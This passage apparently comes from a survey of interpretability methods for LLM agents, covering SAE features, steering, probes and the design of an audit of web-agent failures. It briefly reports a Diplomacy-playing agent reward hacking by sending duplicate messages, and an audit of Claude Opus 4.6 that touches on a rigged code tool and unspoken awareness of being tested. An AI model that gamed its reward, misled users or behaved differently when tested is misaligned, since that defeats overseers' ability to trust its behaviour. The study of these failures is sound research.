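Here $\sigma$ contains the standard deviation of each dimension of the activations, and the minus sign makes the vector point towards valid actions. They added $\alpha \hat v$ to the residual stream at different positions, layers and strengths. It worked best at layer 17, at the start of the element's specification. They then tested the same vector on prompts that showed the actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON.

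| Strength $\alpha$ | Invented actions fixed | Valid actions broken | Fixed, numbered list | Broken, numbered list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.9% | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0.0% |
| 20 | 75.6% | 3.1% | 41.9% | 2.3% |
| 40 | 85.4% | 7.0% | 58.1% | 7.0% |

At a strength of 80, steering fixed nothing and broke 97% of the valid actions. At a strength of 40, it would reduce the number of invented actions in a typical 1,000 from 326 to about 95, including the valid ones it breaks. A "fixed" action is one that appears on the list, but it may not help with the task.

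The 85.4% is also uncertain. Aghzal and colleagues do not give the number of cases, but the percentages fit 35 out of 41, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about 72% to 93%. The figure is the best result from 30 combinations of position, layer and strength. Steering at the last token of the prompt fixed at most 41.5% of cases, even though the probe could already predict failure there. Perhaps a bad action is already more likely at that point but is determined only while the model writes its thought.

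The change of format weakened both the probes and the steering. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the direction is entangled with the way the prompt presents the actions. But the direction can't represent only format, since steering with it still corrected more than half of the invented actions. Training on several formats might help, although adding opposite-day prompts did not fix the truth probes in Gemma 3.

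### Looking for a circuit

Circuit analysis usually assumes that a few components and positions account for a behaviour, which Aghzal and colleagues call localizability. Earlier work on models that answer from retrieved documents had traced hallucinations to MLP layers that outweigh the attention heads. Aghzal and colleagues looked for a similar cause by taking valid actions and either multiplying the output of one MLP layer by ten or adding noise to one attention head. Changing most components had little effect. Some interventions produced invalid actions, but these did not resemble the natural failures. Amplifying the MLP at layer 15 turned one valid name into a string of zeros, whereas a natural failure was a well-formed name such as "Search make, model, or keyword".

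Changing several components together worked only slightly better. The best of more than 40 combinations tripled the output of every attention head in layer 22 and halved the MLP outputs in layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9% of invented actions and broke 2.4% of valid ones. The 8.9% is not quite comparable with the 85%, because these interventions came later, at the start of the element's name, where steering fixed at most 46%.

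These methods are also coarse. Multiplying a whole layer by ten is likely to produce nonsense no matter where the computation happens. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons to reproduce subject-verb agreement, and scaling whole layers would not have found them. The web-agent results are good evidence that no single head or layer causes the failure, but a compact circuit of neurons or features still might.

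The part of the input responsible was also hard to identify. When the model wrote "Search", adding noise to the action list lowered the probability of that word to 0.33, compared with 0.67 after adding noise to the task description. So the list matters, but the experiment does not show which of its properties caused the error. The source also varied between steps. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same element before, so it could still find the name in the history after the researchers corrupted the list.

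### Why a matched failure is hard to make

Patching needs matched runs, but an agent's valid and invented actions usually come from different pages, tasks and histories. The input also changes at every step, so Aghzal and colleagues say that agents violate stationarity, the assumption that a fixed baseline stays comparable from step to step.

They tried to make matched pairs by taking a first step where the model had chosen a valid action, deleting that action from the list and running the model again. The model then invented an element in only 38% of cases. In the others it presumably chose something else from the list, since a page usually offers several reasonable links. The 38% is not far above the overall rate of 32.6%, so deleting the action may have just given the model another ordinary page, and the absence of its first choice is not enough to explain why the model invents an element.

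The paired runs then diverged. At the next step, they took the same action only 28% of the time, and the overlap between the words on their pages was 0.52, where 1 would mean the same vocabulary. This makes it hard to patch between later steps. At the first step, however, the two prompts differ in only one entry, and a 38% yield is enough to work with, since 200 valid first steps would provide 76 pairs. Replacing the deleted entry with another of the same length would also keep the tokens aligned. Aghzal and colleagues do not report patching within these pairs, which seems the most promising remaining experiment.

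### One dictionary at one layer

The SAE analysis is the least developed part of the study. Aghzal and colleagues used a public 131,072-feature SAE for the same chat model and took the ten features whose average strength differed most between invented and valid actions. Most of these features seemed unrelated to the failure, judging by the tokens they promote. The researchers suspect that an SAE trained on ordinary text lacks concepts that arise only when a model acts in an environment, such as keeping track of a goal.

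That may be right, but there are other possible reasons. The researchers analysed only layer 27, the model's last, while the best steering results came from layers 17 and 18. They ranked features by raw difference in strength, which favours features with large activations, and did not check what text activates the features. They also did not report how well the SAE reconstructs activations on web pages, so its dictionary may not have fitted them at all. The paper describes the analysed position in two ways, once as the action list and once as the start of the element's name.

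The general conclusion is that current tools can detect an agent's decision and push it in a better direction, but cannot explain how the model makes it. The evidence comes from one 7-billion-parameter model, one kind of failure and one SAE at one layer. In an appendix, the researchers argue from other people's work that robots, coding agents and tool-calling agents fail in similar ways, but they report no interpretability experiments on these systems. This one careful case casts doubt on Moghadasi and Ghaderi's claim that moving an audit to agents is straightforward, but it does not show that the methods fail on agents in general, especially since the study did not include attribution graphs, neuron circuits or a dictionary trained on trajectories.

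### Whether to call a tool

SAE features did better on a narrower problem. Chat models with access to tools often call one when they should ask the user for missing details, such as which song to play on Spotify and on which device. *To Call or Not to Call* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied this in six chat models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using When2Call, a benchmark of single-turn decisions. The models were right on 92% to 99% of requests that needed a tool, but on only 2% to 42% of those that did not.

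The researchers trained an SAE for each model on about 50 million tokens of web text and then on about 10 million tokens from the benchmark's training set, so the dictionary was adapted to the task, unlike the one in the web-agent study. They recorded activations at the last token of each prompt, and a language model classified each reply as a tool call or a request for information. For each kind of reply, they selected features that ranked high on both difference in mean strength and AUC.

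Five or fewer features usually predicted the decision almost as well as a probe on the raw activations, while the same number of random features did little better than guessing. The researchers appear to have chosen and tested the features on the same examples, which would make the features look slightly more predictive than they are, as in the audit of GPT-2 small.

Shi and colleagues then asked why the models call too often. They defined a margin $m$ as the average strength of the call features minus the average strength of the no-call features, and fitted

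$$P(\text{call}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta m + \beta_0)}}$$

If only the balance between the two groups mattered, $\beta_0$ would be zero and the probability of a tool call would be 50% at $m = 0$. For Qwen3.5-4B, $\beta$ was about 4.0 and $\beta_0$ about 2.1, so the probability was 89% when the two groups were equally strong and fell to 50% only at $m = -2.1/4.0 \approx -0.53$. All six models showed an offset in the same direction, which the researchers call an intrinsic bias towards calling tools. They retrained the SAEs on other layers and with other sparsity levels and random seeds, and found the offset in 34 of 36 cases, including the original SAEs.

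The offset describes the models' behaviour well, but "intrinsic bias" may be the wrong explanation. If each unit of a call feature affects the output more than each unit of a no-call feature, the model will favour calling when the two are equally strong, even without a separate bias.

To test causation, they added a steering vector that weakens the call features and strengthens the no-call features. They set its size from the fit, since shifting the margin by $-\beta_0/\beta$ should cancel the offset. They compared this with adding one sentence to the prompt that told the model to ask before acting if the request lacked necessary details. Each cell gives percent accuracy on requests that need a tool, on requests that do not, and overall.

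| Model | Unmodified | Extra sentence | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96 / 38 / 70 | 68 / 77 / 72 | 92 / 51 / 73 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96 / 38 / 70 | 68 / 79 / 73 | 92 / 55 / 75 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 99 / 2 / 55 | 95 / 16 / 59 | 90 / 9 / 54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 99 / 6 / 57 | 58 / 59 / 59 | 99 / 6 / 57 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 92 / 35 / 66 | 62 / 72 / 66 | 87 / 46 / 68 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 92 / 42 / 69 | 36 / 87 / 59 | 90 / 46 / 70 |

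Steering improved overall accuracy by 1 to 5 points in four of the six models. It had no effect on Gemma 3 4B and made Gemma 3 1B worse. The extra sentence had much larger effects, but usually made the models too reluctant to call tools. In the five models other than Gemma 3 1B, steering preserved about 96% of the tool calls on requests that needed one, and nearly all the calls it removed had a below-average margin. This is good evidence that the features influence the decision.

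The SAE may not have been necessary. On 100 examples from another benchmark, ACEBench, the same steering raised average accuracy across the Qwen and Ministral models from 78% to 83.75%. An ordinary steering vector, made without the SAE, reached 82.75%, a difference of 4 answers out of 400. Letting Qwen3.5-4B reason before it answered was more effective than steering. It raised accuracy on requests that needed no tool from 36% to 59%, and lowered accuracy on requests that did need one by less than a percentage point.

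The base version of Qwen3.5-4B had the offset too, with a 96% probability of a call at equal strength. The tendency to call tools therefore existed before chat training, which reduced it. An auditor who looked only for features new to the chat model might miss the cause of this failure.

### Tool use and a single feature

*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* makes a stronger claim about how compact such behaviour can be. The researchers compared the base model Qwen2.5-3B with a version that others had trained by reinforcement learning to call tools. For the comparison, they used a crosscoder variant that reserves some features for each model and shares the rest between them. They ranked the features reserved for the trained model by Cohen's $d$ between tool-use text and general text, then steered with the top ones.

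Strengthening one feature at layer 13 raised the share of successful tool calls by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts, with a 95% confidence interval of 48 to 82. An ordinary crosscoder needed 33 features for a 70-point gain, though two features already gave 57.5. Steering with a single reserved feature also worked at most other layers tested. The researchers chose the best result from many combinations and have not repeated it on new prompts. Features reserved for the base model had no effect, but the crosscoder's design guarantees this, so it only shows that the code works. A random direction of the same size would have been a more useful control.

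The measure of success is also lenient. A response counts as correct if the name of the tool it calls roughly matches one in the prompt, whether or not it is the right tool for the request. In the published example, the unsteered model says the request is unclear and asks for more details. The steered model makes up a user who wants to split a list of numbers into pairs, and calls a tool to do it. The researchers score the first response as a failure and the second as a success, but by Shi and colleagues' standard the scores would be reversed.

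The researchers interpret features like this one as detecting the structure of a tool-call template, such as its opening marker. They say that steering changes how readily the model produces tool calls, and they do not claim that reinforcement learning gave it a wholly new ability. The study therefore locates a trigger for the format of a tool call. Because it used one response per prompt and returned no tool results, it provides little evidence about how an agent chooses among tools or uses their results.

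### Format and ability after reinforcement learning

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, separate format from ability more carefully, though on mathematics problems and without tools. They trained one SAE on activations pooled from 13 checkpoints of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, from before reinforcement learning to step 600. Since all checkpoints share the dictionary, each feature keeps the same direction throughout, and its drift is the change in its mean strength:

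$$\Delta_f = \bar a_f(T) - \bar a_f(0)$$

Only about ten features changed much. Those that became stronger mostly responded to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the markers around formulas. Those that became weaker included features for the people, objects and units in the problems.

The training rewarded a correct answer only if the model put it in a particular wrapper. Du and colleagues therefore scored responses both strictly, requiring the correct answer in the wrapper, and leniently, ignoring the wrapper. They also steered the original model with the features that training had strengthened.

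| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Wrapper present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Original with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Steering with these features reproduced the apparent benefit of training, while steering in random directions did not. Most of that benefit came from answer format. The strict score alone could easily have led someone to conclude that the features represent mathematical ability. Longer training did raise lenient accuracy from 30% to 41%, so reinforcement learning can improve more than format.

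The researchers also found a set of features that the model seems to need for arithmetic. Removing them lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 36% to 24%. Removing formatting features changed accuracy by less than a point, and removing random sets of the same size had almost no effect. But activating the arithmetic features in the original model recovered only 6 points of a 34-point gain. A feature can thus be necessary for a behaviour without being enough to produce it, and an audit that tests candidates only by steering would miss such features.

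This transfers to agents only to a limited extent. The model answered each problem in one response, and the SAE left about half of the variance unexplained. The causal tests gave clear results on the 1.5-billion-parameter model but were inconclusive at 3 and 7 billion, although the strengthened features in those larger models were also mostly about formatting.

### Thousands of games of Diplomacy

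*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the only study here that uses features to analyse long runs, but it did not examine the agent's internals. The researchers trained Qwen3-235B-A22B to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and betray one another. The agent used tools to send messages, keep a diary and submit orders. Two training runs, each of 25 batches, produced 6,400 trajectories of about 50,000 tokens each. The agent's score improved in one run and stalled in the other.

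Yan and colleagues ran the transcripts through a different model, Gemma 3 27B, in overlapping pieces of 1,024 tokens, and recorded the activations of its Gemma Scope 2 features on the text the agent wrote. This avoids training a dictionary for a 235-billion-parameter model. But the features reflect what Gemma detects in the text, so they cannot reveal anything the agent computed but did not write down.

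The researchers combined each feature's activations over a trajectory in four ways (whether it was ever active, its maximum, its mean and its sum) and looked for correlations with the training step. Because many single features meant little, they used a language model to group those with similar explanations. Another model was then given two 250-token excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and had to put them in order. Adding a description of the behaviour linked to a feature or group helped significantly for 26 of 29 groups, compared with 9 of 20 single features. Descriptions helped for only 3 of 14 hypotheses that a language model had proposed after reading summaries of the games, though long-term strategies are hard to see in such short excerpts.

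The descriptions were less useful to people. In a study with 32 volunteers, 7 of 12 groups of features and 1 of 6 hypotheses from summaries improved their accuracy. One description, about diplomacy in foreign languages, lowered accuracy by 28 points, and several of the excerpts contained no foreign language. Experts who had worked on the training environment had rated most of the hypotheses interpretable and helpful, so such ratings are a poor substitute for testing whether an explanation helps anyone.

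From batch 6, a classifier using 20 features could also tell whether a trajectory came from the successful or the unsuccessful run with an AUC above 0.8, three batches before the rewards diverged. Most of the signal came from one feature, which was active when the agent used the tool that ends a phase of the game. Only the successful agent learned to use this tool correctly, which is a plausible and specific explanation for the other's failure. Counting calls to the tool would probably have shown the difference too, once someone knew to look. With only one run of each kind, the classifier could have picked up any difference between them, so it is too early to call this a warning sign for other runs.

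The researchers' best-supported finding concerns reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its reward works. The agent earned 0.02 points for every message it sent during certain phases, and the researchers discovered through one feature that it had started sending duplicates. While looking into this, they noticed that it was also writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A plain text search, which did not depend on the SAE, confirmed that both habits became more common late in training.

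Yan and colleagues also put ten of the discovered behaviours into the prompt of an untrained agent, and its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. They report this as significant, with $t = 2.91$. However, they describe ten games in each condition, and with the published standard deviations that gives

$$t = \frac{43.65 - 38.20}{\sqrt{8.06^2/10 + 2.24^2/10}} \approx 2.06$$

which is just short of the usual 5% threshold. The reported value would fit 20 games in each condition. Either way, the experiment does not show which of the ten behaviours helped.

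### Investigations at Anthropic

Anthropic's interpretability team now aims to explain why an agent did something harmful in the real world, which would be a harder test than any of these. The cases that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe come from an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, so they did not happen in real-world use. The researchers mainly used the natural language autoencoder and checked its suggestions with other methods.

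The most convincing check is the one on the replies in the wrong language, because anyone with access to the training data can verify the faulty examples without relying on the tool. The attribution graph for the rigged code tool comes from a separate method, but it is also an interpretation of the model's internals, and it does not establish whether the model meant to mislead the user. The checks on unspoken awareness of being tested are weaker still, because they measure rates across many transcripts rather than what the model believed in any one of them.

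Of these cases, the rigged tool is the closest to an agent's decision, but it concerns how the model treated a single tool result. An investigation of a real attack would have to cover a much longer record. Investigators could usually learn what the agent did from the logs, but they would need tools for examining the model's internals to find out what it knew and intended. The audit of Opus 4.6 was least able to corroborate findings about knowledge and intent.

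## Designing a feature audit of agent failures

This example is hypothetical. An auditor wants to know why a web agent fails and can study up to 300 of its trajectories. The agent runs on the chat version of Gemma 3 12B, for which McDougall and colleagues have released dictionaries. The auditor starts with one of these, a residual-stream SAE about two-thirds of the way through the model, with 262,144 features and about 50 active per token. The tasks come from WebArena-Lite, which has 165 on copies of an online shop, the shop's administration pages, a forum, a map and GitLab, a site for managing software. The auditor can reset these copies before every run, which was impossible on the live websites that Aghzal and colleagues used.

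### Comparing runs of the same task

Moghadasi and Ghaderi ran each prompt once, but running each web task once would mostly show which tasks are hard. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues illustrate this in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only these two success rates has an AUC of 0.90 over all 20 runs, but 0.50 within either task. On a large collection of runs, a predictor of this kind reached an AUC of 0.945. In a feature audit, a feature for maps could look like a sign of failure just because the map tasks were hard.

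When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared only runs of the same task, existing monitors did little better than guessing early in a run, with AUCs of 0.50 to 0.55. Probes on the model's activations were also weak at that stage. This is partly unavoidable because every run of a task starts with the same prompt and therefore the same activations. Until the agent's first action, those activations can't predict which runs will fail.

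The auditor therefore needs repeated runs of tasks that the agent sometimes solves. The agent has to sample its actions at random, because always choosing the most likely token would produce nearly identical runs. If it solves a task with probability $q$, the chance that $r$ runs include both a success and a failure is

$$1 - q^r - (1-q)^r$$

If an agent solves a task one time in ten, ten runs have a 65% chance of including both a success and a failure. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found both outcomes in 22% to 41% of the model-task combinations in the collections they analysed. At the lower rate, about 36 of WebArena-Lite's 165 tasks would be suitable, though there may be fewer for a weak agent. If the auditor runs every task ten times and keeps 30 tasks with five failures and five successes each, the 1,650 runs yield 300 useful ones.

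If $f_{ki}$ is a feature's average strength in run $i$ of task $k$, the auditor subtracts the average over that task's ten runs:

$$\tilde f_{ki} = f_{ki} - \bar f_k$$

This removes everything constant within a task, such as the website, the wording of the request and the overall difficulty. The audit can then compare failed and successful runs as before, with a small correction for having estimated 30 averages.

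### Longer runs fail more often

Failed runs also tend to be longer. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs of two multi-agent systems. The failed runs averaged 25.9 steps and 8,347 tokens, and the successful runs averaged 17.2 steps and 5,606 tokens. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reports that length alone predicts a coding agent's failure with an AUC of 0.659, compared with 0.790 for measures of how its actions follow one another.

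Part of the difference in length arises because hard tasks take longer, and *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) identifies difficulty as a confounder of length in coding agents. Comparing runs of the same task removes this part. The rest is harder to remove because failure can itself make a run longer, as when an agent stuck in a loop continues until it reaches its step limit. If the auditor matched failures with successes of the same total length, most of these looping runs would have no match and drop out of the audit. It is better to compare the same early steps in all runs and to include length in the baselines.

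### What counts as a failure

WebArena's automatic scoring sometimes records completed tasks as failures. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the recorded failures of an agent based on GPT-5.5 and found 9 to 14 runs in each of four settings that had completed the task. These made up about 10% of the recorded failures overall. The scoring program had typically rejected a correct answer because of its format, or missed a change that the agent had made on the website.

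The auditor should read all 150 or so failures, because these errors are not random and a feature for an unusual answer format could easily look like a cause of failure. "The keys" may have caused a similar problem in GPT-2 small. Random errors at this rate would do little harm, because if 10% of the failed group are really successes, the average difference between the groups shrinks by only about 10%. The auditor should also read a sample of the recorded successes, since Gan and colleagues reviewed only failures and nobody knows how many of the successes were wrong.

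Their review also found that the failures varied widely. Of the 102 tasks the agent failed in the best setting, it mainly scrolled up and down without learning anything new in 32. It ran out of steps before finishing its search in 13, answered too early in another 13, produced an action in an invalid format in 9 and left a form or edit incomplete in 8. A program could detect some of these failures without looking at activations. Early answers are a more interesting target for a feature audit, because the log shows that the agent stopped but not why it treated its evidence as sufficient.

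### When the failure began

Gan and colleagues also marked the first consequential error in each run, which they define as the earliest action, omission or unsupported belief that materially reduces the chance of success. An auditor would most like to study this step, but it is hard to find by reading the run.

In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had experts label 1,243 failed runs of web-search agents. The runs had a mean length of 65,100 tokens and a median of 39,400. The team started with 1,674 failures and discarded about a quarter for reasons such as faulty questions, incomplete records or the lack of a single critical step. In each remaining run, an expert marked one critical step and a range of equally defensible positions, which averaged 4.3 messages. A language model first suggested where to look. Only one expert labelled each run, so agreement between experts was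 not measured. The best automatic method matched the exact step 45% of the time.

The agents generated 47% of their tokens after the critical step. An average over a whole failed run would therefore reflect the consequences of the mistake about as much as what led to it.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured the chance of success directly. They took failed runs of a coding agent, rebuilt the state of its files after various steps, and restarted it many times from each one. The share of restarts that succeed estimates $V(h_t)$, the chance of success given the history $h_t$ up to step $t$. The loss at one step is

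$$\Delta_t = V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t)$$

A failure can develop over several steps. For example, suppose that an agent's chance of success starts at 0.6, then falls to 0.5 at step 4, to 0.1 at step 9 and to 0 at step 12. Step 9 accounts for two-thirds of the loss, and steps 4 and 12 account for a sixth each.

The researchers asked four language models to mark the first mistake in 47 failed runs. For 66% of the marked steps, the measured chance of success did not fall, and only 7 of 188 answers named the step with the largest loss. With 16 restarts on each side of a step, noise can easily hide a small drop but is unlikely to hide a large one. Only 4 of the 95 distinct steps they tested showed a drop of 0.2 or more. A human annotator did somewhat better, but 5 of the 10 human-marked steps they tested also showed no drop.

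Two of the models also found mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs. An auditor who uses model judges should include successful runs without labeling them, to measure how often the judges report a mistake that isn't there. Agreement between judges is not enough to show that they are correct. In *ReCast*, all three models agreed on about half of the failures, but they could all have been responding to the same visible symptom.

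Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 restarts per failed run. At that rate, 150 failures would take nearly 50,000 restarts. The auditor could restart runs for 20 of the failures, which would take about 6,600 restarts, and use the results to check a method that takes less compute to locate mistakes in the other 130.

### Why 6,000 steps are not 6,000 observations

At 20 steps per run, the 300 trajectories contain 6,000 steps. It is tempting to treat each step as a separate observation, but steps in the same run share a task, a plan and often a page. If each run has $m$ steps and any two of them have correlation $r$, the variance of an average grows by a factor known as the design effect:

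$$1 + (m-1)r$$

With $m = 20$ and an assumed $r = 0.3$, this is 6.7, so the 6,000 steps carry about as much information as 900 independent ones. Longer runs hardly help, since 100 steps per run would give 30,000 steps worth only about 980 independent ones. For a feature that stays active throughout a run, $r$ may be close to 1, and each run then counts as little more than one observation.

Ignoring the correlation between steps would make results look much more significant than they are. A $t$ of 5.2 would normally be very strong evidence, but correcting for the correlation divides it by $\sqrt{6.7}$, which leaves 2.0. Suppose that none of the 262,144 features were related to failure, but all had a correlation of 0.3 between steps. An audit that treated the steps as independent would still count more than 11,000 of them as significant, even with the Holm correction.

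The simplest solution is to give each feature one value per run, such as its average over the tokens the agent wrote in the chosen steps. The auditor can still choose which steps to include, but the sample size is the number of runs.

### Storing the activations

With equal numbers of failures and successes, the averages in *ReCast* imply about 7,000 tokens per run, or 2.1 million for 300 runs. Storing all 262,144 feature strengths for every token, at four bytes each, would take

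$$2.1\times10^6 \times 262{,}144 \times 4 \approx 2.2\times10^{12}\ \text{bytes}$$

or 2.2 terabytes. But only about 50 features are active on each token, so the auditor can store the number and strength of each active feature and leave out the zeros. At eight bytes per pair, this takes 840 megabytes. The final table, with one value per feature and run, takes about 315 megabytes even with the zeros.

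Web pages could make these runs much longer. Storing 300 runs of the average length in Liang and colleagues' collection would take about 20 terabytes with the zeros and 8 gigabytes without them, so storage is one of the easier problems.

### How many features to test

The Holm correction works as before, but its threshold for the smallest p-value shrinks quickly as the auditor adds features or layers. The last column shows roughly how large the observed Cohen's $d$ must be for the top feature to pass with 150 failures and 150 successes.

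| Layers × features per layer | Number of tests | Limit for the smallest p-value | Smallest $d$ that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 16,384 | 16,384 | $3.1\times10^{-6}$ | 0.55 |
| 1 × 65,536 | 65,536 | $7.6\times10^{-7}$ | 0.58 |
| 1 × 262,144 | 262,144 | $1.9\times10^{-7}$ | 0.62 |
| 4 × 262,144 | 1,048,576 | $4.8\times10^{-8}$ | 0.65 |
| 48 × 262,144 | 12,582,912 | $4.0\times10^{-9}$ | 0.70 |

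Testing all 48 layers with the wider dictionary requires 768 times as many tests as testing one layer with the narrow one, but sensitivity falls only modestly, with the required $d$ rising from 0.55 to 0.70. A bigger problem is that different failures may have different causes.

Suppose that a feature has strength 1 on a share $p$ of the failures and 0 on all other runs. With equal group sizes,

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{2p}{1-p}}$$

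Scrolling loops made up 31% of the GPT-5.5 agent's failures, and early answers made up 13%. If Gemma failed in the same proportions, a perfect marker for scrolling loops would have a $d$ of 0.96 and pass easily, but a perfect marker for early answers would have a $d$ of 0.54 and fail every threshold in the table. An audit that combines all failures will therefore tend to find only the most common kind.

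Comparing only the early-answer failures with the successes solves this for a perfect marker. But there would be only about 19 of these failures, so an imperfect feature would need a $d$ of about 1.3 to pass. An auditor who cares about early answers would do better to collect more of them than to search more layers.

### Scoring features around events

A label for the whole run does not show when a relevant feature should be active. An audit could instead label events within the run, as Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) did in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*. They studied models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. They identified key moments from the path of the robot's arm, without using the SAE, and grouped similar moments into events such as grasping or releasing an object. They then looked for features whose activation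 changed around those events.

For an event at step $t$, they take a feature's strengths $z$ from $w$ steps before to $w$ steps after, and compare them with a template $q$. One template is a brief pulse, highest at the event itself:

$$q_k = 1 - \frac{|k|}{w+1}$$

Here $k$ counts steps from the event and is negative before it. The other two templates are a lasting rise, which is −1 before the event and +1 from the event onwards, and a lasting fall, which reverses the signs.

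They shift each template to have mean zero and scale it to length 1, which gives $\tilde q$. The score is

$$s = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_{k=-w}^{w} \tilde q_k\, z_{t+k}\Big)$$

With a window of two steps on each side, the template for a rise is about (−0.55, −0.55, 0.37, 0.37, 0.37). A feature with strengths (0, 0, 3, 3, 3) scores 3.3 on this template and 1.1 on the pulse. A feature with constant strength scores zero on both, however active it is. The researchers average the scores for each template within a run, keep the highest average, and then average over runs.

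In OpenVLA, one of the two robot models, setting this ranking's top five features to zero, one at a time, lowered the robot's success rate from 68.0% to an average of 48.8%. Zeroing the features with the highest average strength lowered it by less than 5 percentage points, and zeroing random features made almost no difference. Evidence for the ranking was weaker in the other model. In its vision and language part, removing single features had little effect whichever ranking the researchers used. In the part that produces movements, removing almost any highly ranked feature made the robot fail.

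A web agent's log already contains suitable events, such as error messages, repeated actions and submitted forms. The auditor could take every error message and compare runs in which the agent then recovered with runs in which it repeated the mistake. Both should be common, since *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found correct and incorrect steps in both successful and failed runs. Each run still gets one score per feature, so the later statistics do not change. The score measures a change in activation, so features that are constantly active because of the task or website do not affect it.

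The five-step window that Jin and colleagues used on each side of an event would cover more than half of a 20-step run, so a web audit needs a shorter one. A feature whose activation rises when the agent repeats an action may only reflect the repetition, so an auditor looking for a cause should score the steps before it. If the auditor chooses events in advance, the audit can also miss mistakes that leave no trace in the log, such as a false belief about which product the user wants.

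### Baselines and ablations

The comparison with a probe on raw activations matters more with an agent, but it needs a different test. A random split would put runs of the same task in both the training and test data. The auditor should instead train on 24 tasks, test on the other six, and rotate until every task has been in the test set. The AUC should also compare only runs of the same task. Only 750 of the design's 22,500 pairs of a failed and a successful run, about 3%, come from the same task, so an AUC over all pairs would mostly measure differences between tasks.

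A second baseline should use only information from the log, such as the number of steps, repeated actions and error messages so far. *ReCast* is a demanding baseline for locating mistakes. It trains a small network on the activations of a separate model that reads the transcript. The network picked the labelled step in 45% and 33% of runs on two test sets, compared with 16% and 6% for random choice. But those labels come from people reading transcripts, so they may have the problems that Shen and colleagues found.

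The auditor should use fresh runs of the same tasks in place of new random seeds. The auditor should also repeat part of the audit with a different layout for the page and list of actions, since changing the layout weakened both probes and steering in the earlier study of web agents.

The auditor should then ablate, or remove, related features as a group and compare the result with removing random groups of similar total strength. It makes sense to begin with single steps where the agent chose badly, because the auditor can measure how the ablation changes the probability of the chosen action without running the website. Full runs are a stricter test, but many are needed. For a standard test with 80% power, detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 60% takes nearly 400 runs with the ablation and as many without it. Detecting a rise from 50% to 70% takes about 90 of each.

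In the robot study, an SAE explained 99.9% of the variance in the activations at one layer of OpenVLA, but the robot never succeeded when the reconstruction replaced them. Small reconstruction errors probably changed its movements and then accumulated. The auditor should therefore check that Gemma can still complete some tasks with the reconstruction in place before relying on an SAE.

### Replaying from a saved state

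To find out whether something in the history caused a failure, the auditor can return to an earlier step, change one thing and let the agent continue. This requires restoring both the website and the agent's context to that step. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that saves an agent's environment and creates separate branches from it, but going back does not remove later events from the agent's context, so the auditor has to restore the context separately.

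*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) counts a restored state as a good copy if any fixed sequence of actions, up to some length, has the same distribution of results from it as from the original state. A physics simulator can meet this standard exactly. In the simulator described in *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026), the same actions always produce identical results, so two branches differ only because of the researcher's change.

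Runs on real software are harder to replay. Shen and colleagues could replay 70 of 94 coding runs, and the others printed values that changed each time. *AndroidFlux* (2026), a test of how phone agents recover from mistakes, reproduced 65 of 80 error states by repeating the recorded actions and rebuilt the other 15 by hand, often because an earlier task had left something behind. Saving the state of the websites during the original run would avoid much of this. The auditor should also report how many runs could not be replayed, since agents may fail in those runs for different reasons than in the replayable ones.

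Changing the agent's history but not the website measures only what *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes as the direct effect of what the agent is shown, given the actual state of the world. Suppose the agent misreads a price and then orders the wrong product. If the auditor corrects the price in the history, the website will still contain an order that the corrected history does not explain. To measure the full effect of the mistake, the auditor has to branch the run before the order.

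These branches can also supply the matched pairs that activation patching needs. The auditor could replace a misleading link name with a clear one of the same length in tokens, then restart the agent 20 times from each version. If the success rates differ, copying activations between the two prompts can show where the link's information matters. With 20 restarts per version and success rates around 50%, only differences of about 30 percentage points or more would be distinguishable from chance.

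An audit needs unchanged restarts as a control because a failed agent may succeed on a second attempt anyway. Liang and colleagues inserted advice into failed runs of a search agent based on Kimi K2.6, at the step where their method had located the mistake. With the advice, 17.4% of the runs succeeded, compared with 9.4% when they were restarted without it.

| Step in the GPT-2 audit | Status | In the agent audit |
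|---|---|---|
| Run each prompt once | Replaced | Repeat tasks that have both outcomes |
| Score the first word | Replaced | Automatic scoring, then human review |
| Encode activations with an SAE | Modified | Check the fit on trajectories; store only active features |
| Average the last three tokens | Replaced | Average chosen steps, or score features around events |
| Compute $d$ and Welch's $t$ | Modified | One value per run, relative to the task average |
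| Apply the Holm correction | Unchanged | Same rule, with a smaller threshold |
| Read the published labels | Modified | Write new labels from the agent's transcripts |
| Compare with a raw-activation probe | Modified | Hold out whole tasks; add a baseline from the log |
| Repeat with new random seeds | Modified | Use fresh runs, other tasks and another prompt format |
| Remove the top feature | Modified | Remove groups, at single steps and then in full runs |
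| Compare different objects in the prompt | Replaced | Change one thing in a saved state and restart |
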